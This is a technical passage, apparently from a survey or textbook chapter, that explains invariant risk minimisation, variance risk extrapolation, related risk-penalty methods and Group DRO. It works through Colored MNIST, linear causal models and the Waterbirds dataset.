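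To remove this advantage, Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings drawn from the same ranges, using squared error as the loss. IRM still had clearly lower test loss than ERM. However, the IRM network with the best training objective had a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs 0, halfway between the two labels. The invariance penalty helps on this dataset, but the training objective is a poor way to choose the settings.

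Recent papers tune hyperparameters on different kinds of data. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses part of the test set. These images are separate from the ones in the final test, but both sets have the reversed colours, so this is still oracle selection (choosing hyperparameters with labelled data from the test environment). *GRIT* uses a stricter protocol. It tunes on 10,000 separate digits, with colour disagreeing with the label 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and keeps the 90% case for the final evaluation.

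### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. IRM then looks for the pair that minimises the total training risk,

Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ),

on the condition that, in every training environment e, no other classifier on the same features has a lower risk than w. The problem has two levels because testing a candidate Φ against this condition means solving a separate minimisation for each environment.

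With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier predicts the average label given the features. The condition then requires this average to be the same in every environment wherever the same feature values occur. On Colored MNIST, the probability that the label is 1 is as follows:

| What the features contain | Example | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
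| Colour | red | 0.80 | 0.90 | no |
| Shape | digit from 5 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | yes |
| Both | red digit from 5 to 9 | 0.92 | 0.96 | no |
| Neither | any image | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |

The best classifier that uses only colour is 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is optimal in both. IRM requires a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Shape and the empty representation both meet this condition, and IRM favours shape because it has the lower risk.

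IRM can exclude colour only if the loss depends on how confident the predictions are. With the 0-1 loss, the best colour-based classifier is "red means 1" in both environments, so colour would also meet IRM's condition.

### The gradient penalty in IRMv1

The two-level problem is very hard to solve for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version called IRMv1. In a task with two labels, the network Φ outputs a single number, and the classifier multiplies this number by w, which stays fixed at 1. If 1 is the best multiplier in environment e, the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero at that point. IRMv1 penalises the square of this derivative:

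Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM with equally weighted environments.

Suppose that the label y and the colour c take the values −1 and +1, the risk is half the mean squared error, and the network outputs t·c. The average of c·y is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so the derivatives are t(t − 0.6) and t(t − 0.8). Both are zero only at t = 0. The total risk is lowest at t = 0.7, where it is 0.51 and the squared derivatives sum to 0.0098.

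For shape, the corresponding average is 0.5 in both environments, so a predictor that outputs 0.5 times the shape code has zero penalty. Its total risk is 0.75, compared with 0.51 for colour, so colour is better when λ is zero. Once λ exceeds about 25, the shape predictor has a lower objective than any predictor that uses colour alone.

Training a network to reach this solution is harder than it looks from the calculation. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* found that, even in a two-variable version of the problem, the loss often rises along the path from ERM's solution to the invariant one. This may be one reason the settings matter so much. The winning settings listed in *Fishr* include a warm-up of 190 steps and a λ of about 91,257, though they are for a different loss from the one in the example above.

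A predictor can also have zero penalty under IRMv1 without meeting IRM's condition. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, digit group and colour, and computed the exact solutions for squared error. With the original probabilities, IRMv1 in the limit of large λ finds the shape predictor. That predictor's risk is 0.375 when the colours reverse, compared with 0.985 for ERM and 0.5 for always predicting 0.

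Kamath and colleagues then lowered the label noise to 0.1 and had colour disagree with the label with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, which makes shape the better clue in both. The limit of IRMv1 depends on colour more than ERM does. Its predictions are too confident on images where the clues agree and not confident enough where they conflict, and the two errors cancel in the derivative. With colour reversed, its risk is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for exact IRM. When they trained networks on images with these probabilities, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally badly.

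In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues built variants of Colored MNIST in which the environment strongly influences both the label and the spurious feature. IRM's performance dropped sharply on these variants.

### Does the label noise create the failure?

One could object that the failure is built into the dataset. Arjovsky and colleagues say that they made the label correlate more strongly with colour. Step 2 of the construction makes a quarter of the labels disagree with the digits, and without it the shape rule would never be wrong. At any noise level below 15%, shape has a lower pooled error than colour. Photographs labelled by people usually have far less label noise, so one might expect ERM to learn the object there.

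The objection is correct about this dataset. Colour has the lowest pooled risk, so a method that minimises pooled risk has to use it. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that ERM can depend on a spurious feature even when the stable feature predicts the label perfectly.

The tasks are deliberately easy, and each of their conditions rules out a simpler explanation for failure. The stable feature determines the label and has the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature takes two values in training and is independent of the stable feature given the label. It is also a separate input, so the classifier does not have to disentangle the two features.

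One of their tasks uses MNIST digits with correct labels, plus one extra input that represents background colour. A linear classifier could separate the two classes perfectly without the extra input. Yet the stronger the correlation between colour and label in training, the less accurate the trained classifier was when they reversed the colours at test time.

In such a task, many classifiers have zero training error, and only some of them use colour. Minimising the error rate does not favour either kind, so which kind is learned depends on the training procedure. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two ways training leads to a classifier that uses colour.

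### Geometric skew

On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent with the logistic loss gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, under some conditions. Among the linear classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label, this is the one with the shortest weight vector.

We call the examples whose colour matches their label the majority and the others the minority. Suppose a single number s measures shape, positive for one label and negative for the other, and colour c is +1 or −1. The majority is large and contains some borderline examples, at s = 0.5 and s = −0.5. The minority is small and happens to contain none, so its examples closest to s = 0 are at s = 5 and s = −5.

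A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 2 to give the borderline examples a score of 1. The max-margin classifier, 0.4s + 0.8c, classifies all the training examples correctly with a weight vector of length only 0.89. But if a borderline example with s = 0.5 and c = 1 changes colour, its score drops from 1 to −0.6 and the classifier misclassifies it. The same happens to every majority example with s between −2 and 2.

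Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew and prove a general version of the result. Let r be the length of the shape weights needed to classify the minority alone, divided by the length needed to classify all the examples. If colour takes the values ±1, its weight in the max-margin classifier is between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. For r = 0.04, the colour weight is at least 0.6, so changing the colour of a majority example lowers its score by at least 1.2. For r = 0.9, the colour weight is at most about 0.11.

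The argument requires r to be small when the minority is small. Experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, support this, because the necessary weights grew with the number of training examples. Nagarajan and colleagues do not prove that the weights must grow, but they suspect the growth occurs because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples.

Arjovsky and colleagues had made a related point with a regression that has more inputs than training examples. In their example, predicting from the cause takes weights of about a million, while predicting from the effect takes tiny ones, so a training procedure biased toward small weights will use the effect.

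### Statistical skew

If the minority examples are as close to the boundary as the majority ones, the max-margin classifier ignores colour, but gradient descent may take an extremely long time to converge to that classifier.

Take the simplest case, where s is always equal to the label y, and colour equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The loss is exp(−y·score) and both weights start at zero. Solving the equations for gradient descent in continuous time gives the ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight after time t:

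ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)] / ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

For p = 0.9, the ratio starts at 0.8. It falls to 0.17 at t = 1,000 and is still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000.

The cause is the order in which the examples affect the weights. At first all examples have the same loss, so the 90% whose colour matches their label dominate the average gradient and push the colour weight up. Later the minority examples have larger losses, and their gradients slow the colour weight's growth relative to the shape weight's, but by then all the losses and gradients are close to zero. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in any of their easy tasks without geometric skew, the ratio of the two contributions to the score shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. It shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

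This does limited harm in the four-point example, because shape always outweighs colour, so reversing the colours causes no mistakes. At t = 1,000, mistakes would appear only if the colour signal were about six times as strong at test time as in training. The danger is greater when the shape signal is faint for some examples.

To test whether the effect also occurs in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. They trained one network on both copies in equal numbers. For another, they duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the contradicting one by ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't change the geometry of the data, so any difference between the networks has to come from the proportions. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network trained on the unequal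 mix was less robust to changes in the spurious feature.

### How far this answers the objection

These results show that ERM can depend on a spurious feature even without label noise, although the proofs cover only linear classifiers. The noise may still account for much of the drop in accuracy on Colored MNIST. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to CIFAR-10 images, with a colour that correlated with the class only in training. A deep network's accuracy fell by a little over 10% at test time. On Colored MNIST, ERM's accuracy drops by 70 percentage points from training to test. The two tasks differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the drop on Colored MNIST should not be taken as typical.

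They also found failures that can't be detected by looking for correlations between colour and label. In a set of cat and dog photographs, they tinted most of the training images blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. When every test image was green, a deep network's accuracy fell by more than 20%. They attribute the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

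Other training objectives may also fail when a perfectly reliable feature is available. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies an objective that rewards representations for keeping each class compact and the classes well apart. Its model has two binary inputs, like the reduced version of Colored MNIST, but one always equals the label, while the other disagrees with it with a small probability in training. A representation built only on the second input comes close to the best possible value of the objective, and the gap shrinks to zero as the probability of disagreement does. If the second input disagrees with the label 1% of the time in training and 99% of the time at test, the resulting classifier is wrong on 99% of test examples.

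Zhou and colleagues then added an IRM-style invariance condition, which requires the same coding operator to be optimal in every training environment. The unreliable representation meets this condition exactly, because the condition concerns how the representation arranges the classes, and that arrangement can stay the same while the relation between the feature and the label changes.

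## Penalising the variance of risks across environments: V-REx

The training data of Colored MNIST contain one warning about colour, which is that a colour-based classifier has an error of 20% in one environment and 10% in the other. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) makes such differences part of the training objective. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, the conference version of their 2020 paper, proposed to minimise

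Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m),

where m is the number of training environments. Var is the population variance (1/m) Σ_e (R_e − R̄)², and R̄ is the mean of the m risks. With β = 0 this is ERM with every environment weighted equally. As β increases, unequal risks cost more, and in the limit only predictors with exactly equal risks remain acceptable.

With error rates as the risks, the colour rule on Colored MNIST has an objective of 0.3 + 0.0025β and the shape rule has 0.5, so the shape rule has the lower objective once β exceeds 80. With cross-entropy, which neural networks train on, the threshold is about 90 if the colour-based classifier lowers its confidence to suit each β. A real network can also combine colour and shape, so its dependence on colour would probably fall gradually as β rises.

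### Negative weights on environments

The name "risk extrapolation" comes from a second objective, MM-REx (minimax risk extrapolation), which extends Group DRO. The largest training risk, which Group DRO minimises, equals the largest average one can get by choosing non-negative weights that sum to 1. MM-REx also allows negative weights, down to some limit −α:

max over q of Σ_e q_e R_e, where Σ_e q_e = 1 and every q_e ≥ −α.

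The maximum gives the weight −α to every environment except the worst, which gets 1 + (m − 1)α. The objective is therefore

(1 + mα) · max_e R_e − α · Σ_e R_e.

With two environments, this is the larger risk plus α times the gap between the two. Setting α = 0 gives Group DRO.

Risk is linear in the distribution, so a fixed predictor's risk under the distribution Σ_e q_e P_e is Σ_e q_e R_e, even if some weights q_e are negative. Predictor A has training risks of 0.02 and 0.18, so its MM-REx objective at α = 1 is 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34. This is the risk it would have if the shift from the first environment to the second happened once more.

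The test environment in Colored MNIST is an extrapolation of this kind. Colour disagrees with the label with probability 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. Since 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, the test distribution is 8P_1 − 7P_2, which has no negative probabilities, and MM-REx covers it if α is at least 7. A much smaller α is enough to favour the shape rule, because the colour rule's objective is 0.2 + 0.1α, which exceeds the shape rule's 0.25 once α is above 0.5.

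If a predictor has the same risk r in every training environment, then Σ_e q_e R_e = r for any weights that sum to 1, so its risk stays at r however far the shift continues in the same direction. If the training risks are only nearly equal, the gap grows in proportion to the shift. In Colored MNIST, a gap of 0.01 between the two training risks would mean that risk rises by 0.07 from the first training environment to the test environment.

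This protection covers only the ways the training environments differ, and m environments can differ in at most m − 1 independent directions. If colour had disagreed with the label 15% of the time in both training environments, the colour rule would have had equal risks in both, and its variance penalty would have been zero. Krueger and colleagues explicitly assume that variation across the training domains is representative of the variation at test time, although the shifts at test time may be larger.

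### What the penalty does to the gradient

The derivative of the variance with respect to R_e is (2/m)(R_e − R̄). The effect of R_e on the mean drops out because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. The gradient of the V-REx objective is therefore

Σ_e [1 + (2β/m)(R_e − R̄)] · ∇R_e.

Each environment gets a weight that depends on how far its risk lies from the mean, and the weights always sum to m. For two environments with risks of 0.2 and 0.1 and β = 80, the weights are 5 and −3. The easier environment's weight is negative whenever β exceeds 20, so the gradient step pushes towards a higher loss on its examples. Krueger and colleagues call this counter-intuitive but argue that it can be necessary. In their Colored MNIST runs, β = 100 gave the lowest worst-case training risk, so Group DRO would have stopped there. Larger values of β raised the training risks further but made performance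 more consistent across environments.

The negative weights also explain how V-REx can find predictors that worst-case training cannot. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that worst-case training ends at a stationary point of a weighted average of the environments' risks, where no weight is negative. On Colored MNIST, every such average favours predictors that use colour. V-REx is not limited to these averages, because some of its weights can become negative when β is large enough.

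MM-REx can also give environments negative weights, but its weights change abruptly. The worst environment gets a large positive weight and all the others get −α, even if their risks are almost as high, so the weights switch when a different environment becomes the worst. In V-REx, the weights move smoothly towards 1 as the risks converge. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable and more effective, and they suspect its smoother gradient is the reason.

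### An example where the penalty helps

Take one cause and one effect of Y again, but let only the noise in the effect change between environments:

X1 ← Gaussian noise with variance 1  
Y ← X1 + Gaussian noise with variance 1  
X2 ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance s

with s = 0.5 in the first training environment and s = 1.5 in the second. For the predictor aX1 + bX2, the risk under squared error is

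(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + s·b².

As before, the best a is 1 − b, which removes the first term. ERM with equal weights then minimises (1 − b)² + b² and gives b = 0.5.

The two training risks differ by b², so their variance is b⁴/4. The V-REx objective is 2(1 − b)² + 2b² + βb⁴/4, and setting its derivative to zero gives

βb³ + 8b − 4 = 0.

The table shows the solutions for two values of β, and how they perform if the effect later becomes much noisier.

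| Predictor | b | Mean training risk | Gap between training risks | Risk at s = 10 | Risk at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 25.25 |
| V-REx, β = 10 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 2.05 | 17.35 |
| V-REx, β = 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Causal predictor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 10 the gradient weights at the solution are about 1.85 and 0.15. Both are positive, so V-REx is still only reweighting the training data. It gives the predictor that ERM would choose for a noise variance of 1.43, which is between the two training values. Group DRO goes slightly further, to b = 0.4, which V-REx reaches at β = 12.5. V-REx extrapolates only above that value of β. At β = 1,000 the weights are about 11.1 and −9.1, and V-REx gives the best predictor for a noise variance of 6, four times the largest training value.

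Even a large β does not bring b to zero. The variance depends on the fourth power of b, so the penalty is very flat near zero and b falls only as the inverse cube root of β. Getting b down to 0.01 would take a β of about 3.9 million. A small nonzero b need not be a disadvantage, since at s = 10 the predictor with b = 0.14 has a slightly lower risk than the causal one, and it keeps that advantage until s exceeds about 13. ERM's predictor has a higher risk than the causal one once s exceeds 3.

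### An example where the penalty makes things worse

In Arjovsky and colleagues' linear model, σ² is the variance of both the cause and the noise in Y, and it is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The effect X2 always has noise of variance 1. The gap between the two risks is

10 · [(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²],

which is zero only at a = 0 and b = 1. Equal risks therefore require a predictor that ignores the cause and copies the effect.

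A finite β also shifts weight from the cause to the effect. If u = 1 − b, which is also the weight on the cause, the solution satisfies 100βu³ + 64u − 4 = 0. ERM gives the effect a weight of 0.938, while V-REx gives it 0.941 at β = 10 and 0.972 at β = 1,000. If a hospital records X2 as 0 for everyone, with σ² = 10, the fully penalised predictor outputs 0 for every patient. Its risk is 20, compared with 18.8 for ERM and 10 for the causal predictor.

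The penalty moves the predictor the wrong way because Y is harder to predict in the second environment. The causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it heavily for a difference that no one could remove using the cause alone. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contains the same algebra for a general version of the model and acknowledges the weakness. V-REx penalises differences in risk whether they arise because the model fits an environment badly or because the environment is noisy, so it may force equally bad predictions everywhere.

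In their simulations with ten causes and ten effects, V-REx estimated the weights with a mean squared error of at most 0.008 in every setup where the noise in the effects varied between environments. When the noise in Y varied, its error on the effects' weights reached 19.2 in one setup without a hidden variable, compared with 0.10 for IRM.

Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for the noise by subtracting each environment's variance of Y from its risk. In the setup just mentioned, this lowered the error on the effects from 19.2 to 1.04, which was still ten times IRM's error. The correction also worsened results in setups where V-REx had worked, in one case raising the error on the causes from 0.001 to 0.82.

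The two-input model suggests why this baseline is a poor choice. The variance of Y there is 2σ², and a predictor that always outputs 0 has the same risk. After the subtraction, this useless predictor has zero risk in both environments and so satisfies the equality. Subtracting σ² instead, the variance of Y given its cause, would make V-REx recover the causal predictor in the limit. But the analyst would have to know how noisy Y is given its causes before knowing which inputs are the causes.

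### The two theorems

Krueger and colleagues proved two results about when equal risks identify the causal predictor. In both, a predictor satisfies the REx principle if it has the lowest risk among predictors whose risks are exactly equal across a given set of environments. Both results assume that the inputs include every direct cause of Y and that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs. They also assume homoskedasticity, meaning that Y is equally hard to predict from its causes at every input value.

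The first theorem covers linear structural equation models with Gaussian noise and squared error. If the environments include three different interventions on each input, and each intervention sets that input to a constant, then a predictor that satisfies the REx principle has the true causal coefficients.

The model from the successful example shows why three are needed. If an intervention sets X2 to the constant x, the risk of aX1 + bX2 becomes

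(1 − a)² + 1 + b²x².

The values x = 1 and x = −1 give equal risks for any b, so two interventions may not reveal the effect. A third intervention, at x = 2, gives a risk 3b² higher, so all three risks are equal only if b = 0. Similarly, equal risks across three interventions on X1 require a = 1. The general proof uses the fact that a quadratic function takes any one value at most twice.

The number of environments grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so the condition requires 30 interventions for ten inputs. That is far fewer than the number of subsets invariant causal prediction has to test, but each intervention needs a separate environment in which someone has fixed a variable for every example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the successful example above, V-REx approached the causal predictor as β grew, with only two environments, neither of which fixed a variable.

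The second theorem does not assume linearity. It considers every possible intervention on the inputs and a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss (such as cross-entropy) whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted distribution is the true one. A predictor that satisfies the REx principle across all the resulting environments must predict the distribution of Y given its causes at every input. If it predicted a different distribution at some input x, it would have a higher risk than the causal mechanism in the environment where every example has that input.

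This set of environments is infinite, and Krueger and colleagues present the theorem only as insight into how equal risks relate to causes. They add that ERM would not generally find the causal mechanism even with the same set, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each environment. For example, if nearly all the data came from the two training environments of Colored MNIST, ERM would still learn to rely on colour.

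Neither theorem covers Colored MNIST, which has only two training environments, in both of which colour still depends on the label. The evidence that V-REx works there is experimental.

### Colored MNIST and the timing of the penalty

On Colored MNIST, MM-REx reached a test accuracy of 66.1%, slightly below V-REx's 68.7%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* strikes through both figures because they depend on settings tuned on the test environment.

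One of those settings is when the penalty weight increases. Krueger and colleagues got the best results when they began training with a small penalty weight and raised it sharply after about 100 passes through the data. If the weight is large from the start, the network has not yet learned any useful features, and the easiest way to equalise the risks is to predict the same thing for every image. If the increase comes too late, the network has begun to memorise the training examples, so both risks approach zero and so does their variance. On Colored MNIST, ordinary ERM, trained long enough, brought the V-REx penalty close to zero even though its objective does not include the penalty. The classifier had not become invariant, so a low penalty on the training examples is weak evidence of invariance when the network can fit all of them.

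Krueger et al. suggest raising the penalty when overfitting begins, which can be detected with held-out data from the training environments. They based this hypothesis on observing runs on Colored MNIST, and they say it needs testing on another task.

Later results also show that the start of training matters. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023) lists results from Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) for two ways of starting training. V-REx scored 55.2% from random initial weights and 71.6% when the network first trained with ERM for 400 steps. IRM improved similarly, from 52.5% to 69.7%, but Group DRO gained less than two points and stayed below 30%. A network that starts from ERM's solution can still stop relying on colour, provided that the later objective penalises that reliance.

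### Covariate shift in the training environments

Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST to compare V-REx with IRM under a second kind of shift. The relation between colour and label still changed as in the original dataset. In the first variant, the two classes had different frequencies in the two environments. In the second, certain digits were more common in one environment than in the other. In the third, red and green each came in two versions, and the environments used these versions in different proportions. A parameter p set the strength of the imbalance, and at p = 0 the training environments did not overlap.

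V-REx had higher accuracy than IRM in all three variants with IRM's original settings. To rule out bad tuning as the explanation, Krueger and colleagues then drew 340 random settings for each value of p. At small values of p, IRM never did better than guessing, while V-REx did better than guessing in 4.4% of trials with class imbalance, 23.7% with digit imbalance and 2.0% with colour imbalance. Most V-REx settings therefore also failed, and someone without test data would have had trouble finding the ones that worked.

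The third variant shows how the methods differ. IRM compares the best prediction for the same feature value in different environments. If one environment uses only the first version of each colour and the other only the second, no colour value occurs in both. A classifier can then be 80% confident for one version and 90% confident for the other and still meet IRM's condition exactly. V-REx penalises this classifier because its error is 20% in one environment and 10% in the other.

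Photographs and drawings of real objects have given V-REx no comparable advantage, and on standard benchmarks its accuracy is close to ERM's.

### Control tasks

Krueger and colleagues also tested V-REx in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They modified tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots. The agent saw a noisy version of the robot's state, plus noise-free copies of one or two state components multiplied by a factor η. In the two training environments, η was 1 and 2, and at test time it was 3. The agent also learned to predict its next three rewards. The copied components were more informative for this than the noisy state, but their relationship to the rewards depended on η.

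They tuned the penalty on one task, balancing a pole on a cart, and evaluated it on two others, a walking robot and a finger that spins an object. Averaged over ten runs, V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM. The protocol is stricter than the one for Colored MNIST, because they didn't use the evaluation tasks for tuning. The test still suits V-REx well, since the shift from η = 1 to η = 2 in training continues in the same direction to η = 3. It also goes slightly beyond the theory, because the distribution at η = 3 isn't a weighted combination of those at η = 1 and η = 2.

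*VIBR* (Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues, 2023) applies the variance penalty to robots that act from camera images. It shows the learner several views of the same scene with different visual distractions. The loss is the Bellman residual, the squared difference between an action's estimated value and the sum of its reward and the discounted value of what follows. VIBR computes this residual for every pair of views, using one view to estimate the action's value and the other to estimate the value of what follows, and penalises both the average and the variance over pairs.

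This application avoids the problem that caused the failure in the linear example. Every view shows the same underlying state with the same reward, so the underlying task is equally hard in every view, although distractions can make the state harder to see. Dupuis and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark with changing backgrounds, colours and camera positions. Their method uses both the variance penalty and training on pairs of views, so these results do not show how much the penalty alone contributes.

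### Penalties on the variance within one dataset

Methods before V-REx also penalised variance, but they measured how much the loss varies between individual examples rather than how much the risk varies between environments. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, added a term based on the variance between examples to the average loss. They aimed to improve generalisation to new examples from the same source, since an average of less variable losses estimates the true risk more reliably. Namkoong and Duchi (2017) connected this penalty to worst-case training over small changes in the weights of the examples.

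Penalising the variance in loss between individual examples would not help on Colored MNIST. With the 0-1 loss, a rule with error rate p has variance p(1 − p). On the pooled data, this is about 0.13 for the colour rule and 0.19 for the shape rule, so the penalty adds to the colour rule's advantage. V-REx can reject the colour rule only because it averages the losses within each environment before computing the variance.

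Williamson and Menon (2019) proposed measuring unfairness by the absolute difference between two groups' risks, which is closer to V-REx. With two environments, MM-REx penalises the same quantity. In fairness research, equal risks are the goal, whereas Krueger and colleagues use them as a means of predicting well in new environments.

### Risk Variance Penalization and quantiles of risk

In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) proposed RVP, which minimises the mean risk plus λ times the standard deviation of the risks, rather than their variance. They showed that this objective equals the largest weighted average of the risks when the weights sum to 1, may be negative, and lie within a certain distance of equal weights. RVP is therefore itself a form of risk extrapolation. With two environments, it is exactly equivalent to MM-REx. With more, Xie and colleagues match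 the RVP and MM-REx objectives for a given predictor, but the λ this requires can differ between predictors.

In the successful example above, RVP gives b = 2/(4 + λ), so λ = 10 has about the same effect as β = 1,000 in V-REx. RVP penalises the standard deviation of the risks, which shrinks with b², while the variance shrinks with b⁴, so RVP's penalty weakens more slowly as the risks converge.

They also propose a way to choose λ without test data. If the training environments are random draws from a population, the RVP objective is approximately an upper confidence bound on the expected risk in that population. For three training environments and the 97.5% normal quantile, λ = 1.96/√3, or about 1.13. The approximation relies on a large number of environments, so using it with three is hard to justify. The bound also applies to average risk within the population, not to risk in environments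 outside it. With two training environments, as in Colored MNIST, the same formula gives λ = 1.39. The objective is then 0.22 for the colour rule and 0.25 for the shape rule, so minimising it favours colour. The shape rule has the lower objective only if λ exceeds 2.

Eastwood and colleagues, in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, minimise a quantile of the risk instead of its mean. If the 95th percentile of a predictor's risk is low, its risk is low in 95% of environments drawn from the population. If the risks follow a normal distribution, a quantile is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations, which is the same formula as RVP with a larger λ. The colour rule's risk has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so shape looks better only from just beyond the 97.5th percentile. In the comparison that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the method scored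 71.4% on Colored MNIST after initial training with ERM, almost the same as V-REx.

Xie and colleagues also tested training that equalises the risks without minimising them. They drove both training risks towards a common target, first 0.5 and later 5,000, and compared normal Colored MNIST with a version in which half the labels were flipped, so that shape carried no information. The best test accuracy was almost the same in both versions, which means that the networks had ignored shape. The target of 0.5 may have contributed to this, because if the loss was cross-entropy, a classifier based on shape alone could not have reached a risk below 0.56. Still, the experiment, like the linear failure, shows that equal risks do not by themselves lead to the stable feature.

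### Matching the whole distribution of losses

Two environments can have the same average loss even if one has many moderate errors and the other a few severe ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore match the entire distribution of losses across environments, using a kernel-based distance between distributions. To save computation, they compare only the environment with the highest average loss against all environments combined. Their method scored 72.4% on Colored MNIST after initial training with ERM, compared with 71.6% for V-REx, but the reported uncertainties of 1.0 and 0.5 points are large enough to account for the difference. Estimating a distribution takes more examples per training step than estimating a mean, and they needed batches of 70 to 100 on most of their image datasets.

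Matching distributions also fails on the linear model. The predictor that copies X2 meets this stricter condition because its error equals the noise in X2, which has the same distribution in both environments. The causal predictor's errors are more spread out in the second environment, so it still fails the condition.

### Weighted risk invariance

A related problem can arise even if the relation between Y and its causes is identical everywhere. Suppose some handwritten digits have 10% label noise and others 40%, and the noisier kind makes up half of one environment and 80% of the other. The shape rule then has an error of 25% in the first and 34% in the second. V-REx penalises the shape rule for this difference, even though only the proportion of noisier digits differs between the environments.

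Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, correct for this by weighting each example by the density of its invariant features in the other environment before comparing risks. In the example above, the first environment's weighted risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.17, and the second's is the same. They prove that, in a linear model, equalising the weighted risks excludes all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments are not degenerate.

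They tested the idea on a version of Colored MNIST in which the label noise depends on the digit. When both environments had the same mix of digits, the variance penalty was zero for a predictor based on the digit and positive for one based on colour, as it should be. When the mix differed, the penalty was 0.0011 for the digit and 0.0004 for colour, so it favoured the wrong feature. The accuracies of trained networks followed the same pattern:

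| Method | Same mix of digits | Different mix of digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

Wong and colleagues selected all four models with validation data from the test environment, so these figures are what each method can achieve with oracle selection. Their method also needs the density of the invariant features, which nobody knows before finding those features. The algorithm alternates between estimating the densities and training the predictor, and they do not guarantee that it converges. The correction also does not extend to the linear model with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, because the noise in Y changes there even between examples with the same cause.

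## Waterbirds: small groups, worst-group training and networks that fit every example

Waterbirds is an image dataset for classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study training that minimises the largest risk across groups. On Colored MNIST, such training fails if the groups are the two environments, because relying on colour gives a lower risk than relying on digit shape in both. On Waterbirds, the groups are combinations of bird and background, so relying on the background gives a high risk in some of them. Worst-case training can still fail here, because a large network can fit every training example, and it then makes little difference whether training minimises the average risk or the largest group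 risk.

### Four groups of very different size

Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of an existing collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background, which gives these group sizes:

| | Land background | Water background |
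|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies every image in the two large groups correctly but misclassifies all 240 images in the two small ones, which make up 5% of the 4,795 images. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy in the group where it does worst, is therefore 0%.

In the test set, half the images of each kind of bird have a land background and half have a water background, so that the rare combinations have enough images for a reliable estimate. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their shares of the training data when they report average accuracy.

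They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy. The smallest group makes up 1.2% of the training data, so a 40% error rate there adds about half a percentage point to the average error.

### Group DRO step by step

Group DRO minimises the largest of the group risks, each estimated from that group's training examples. Finding the worst group exactly would require a pass through all the data before every update. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q_g for each group, with the weights summing to 1, and repeat four steps:

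1. Choose a group at random, each with the same probability, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the network for this example, with the step multiplied by q_g.

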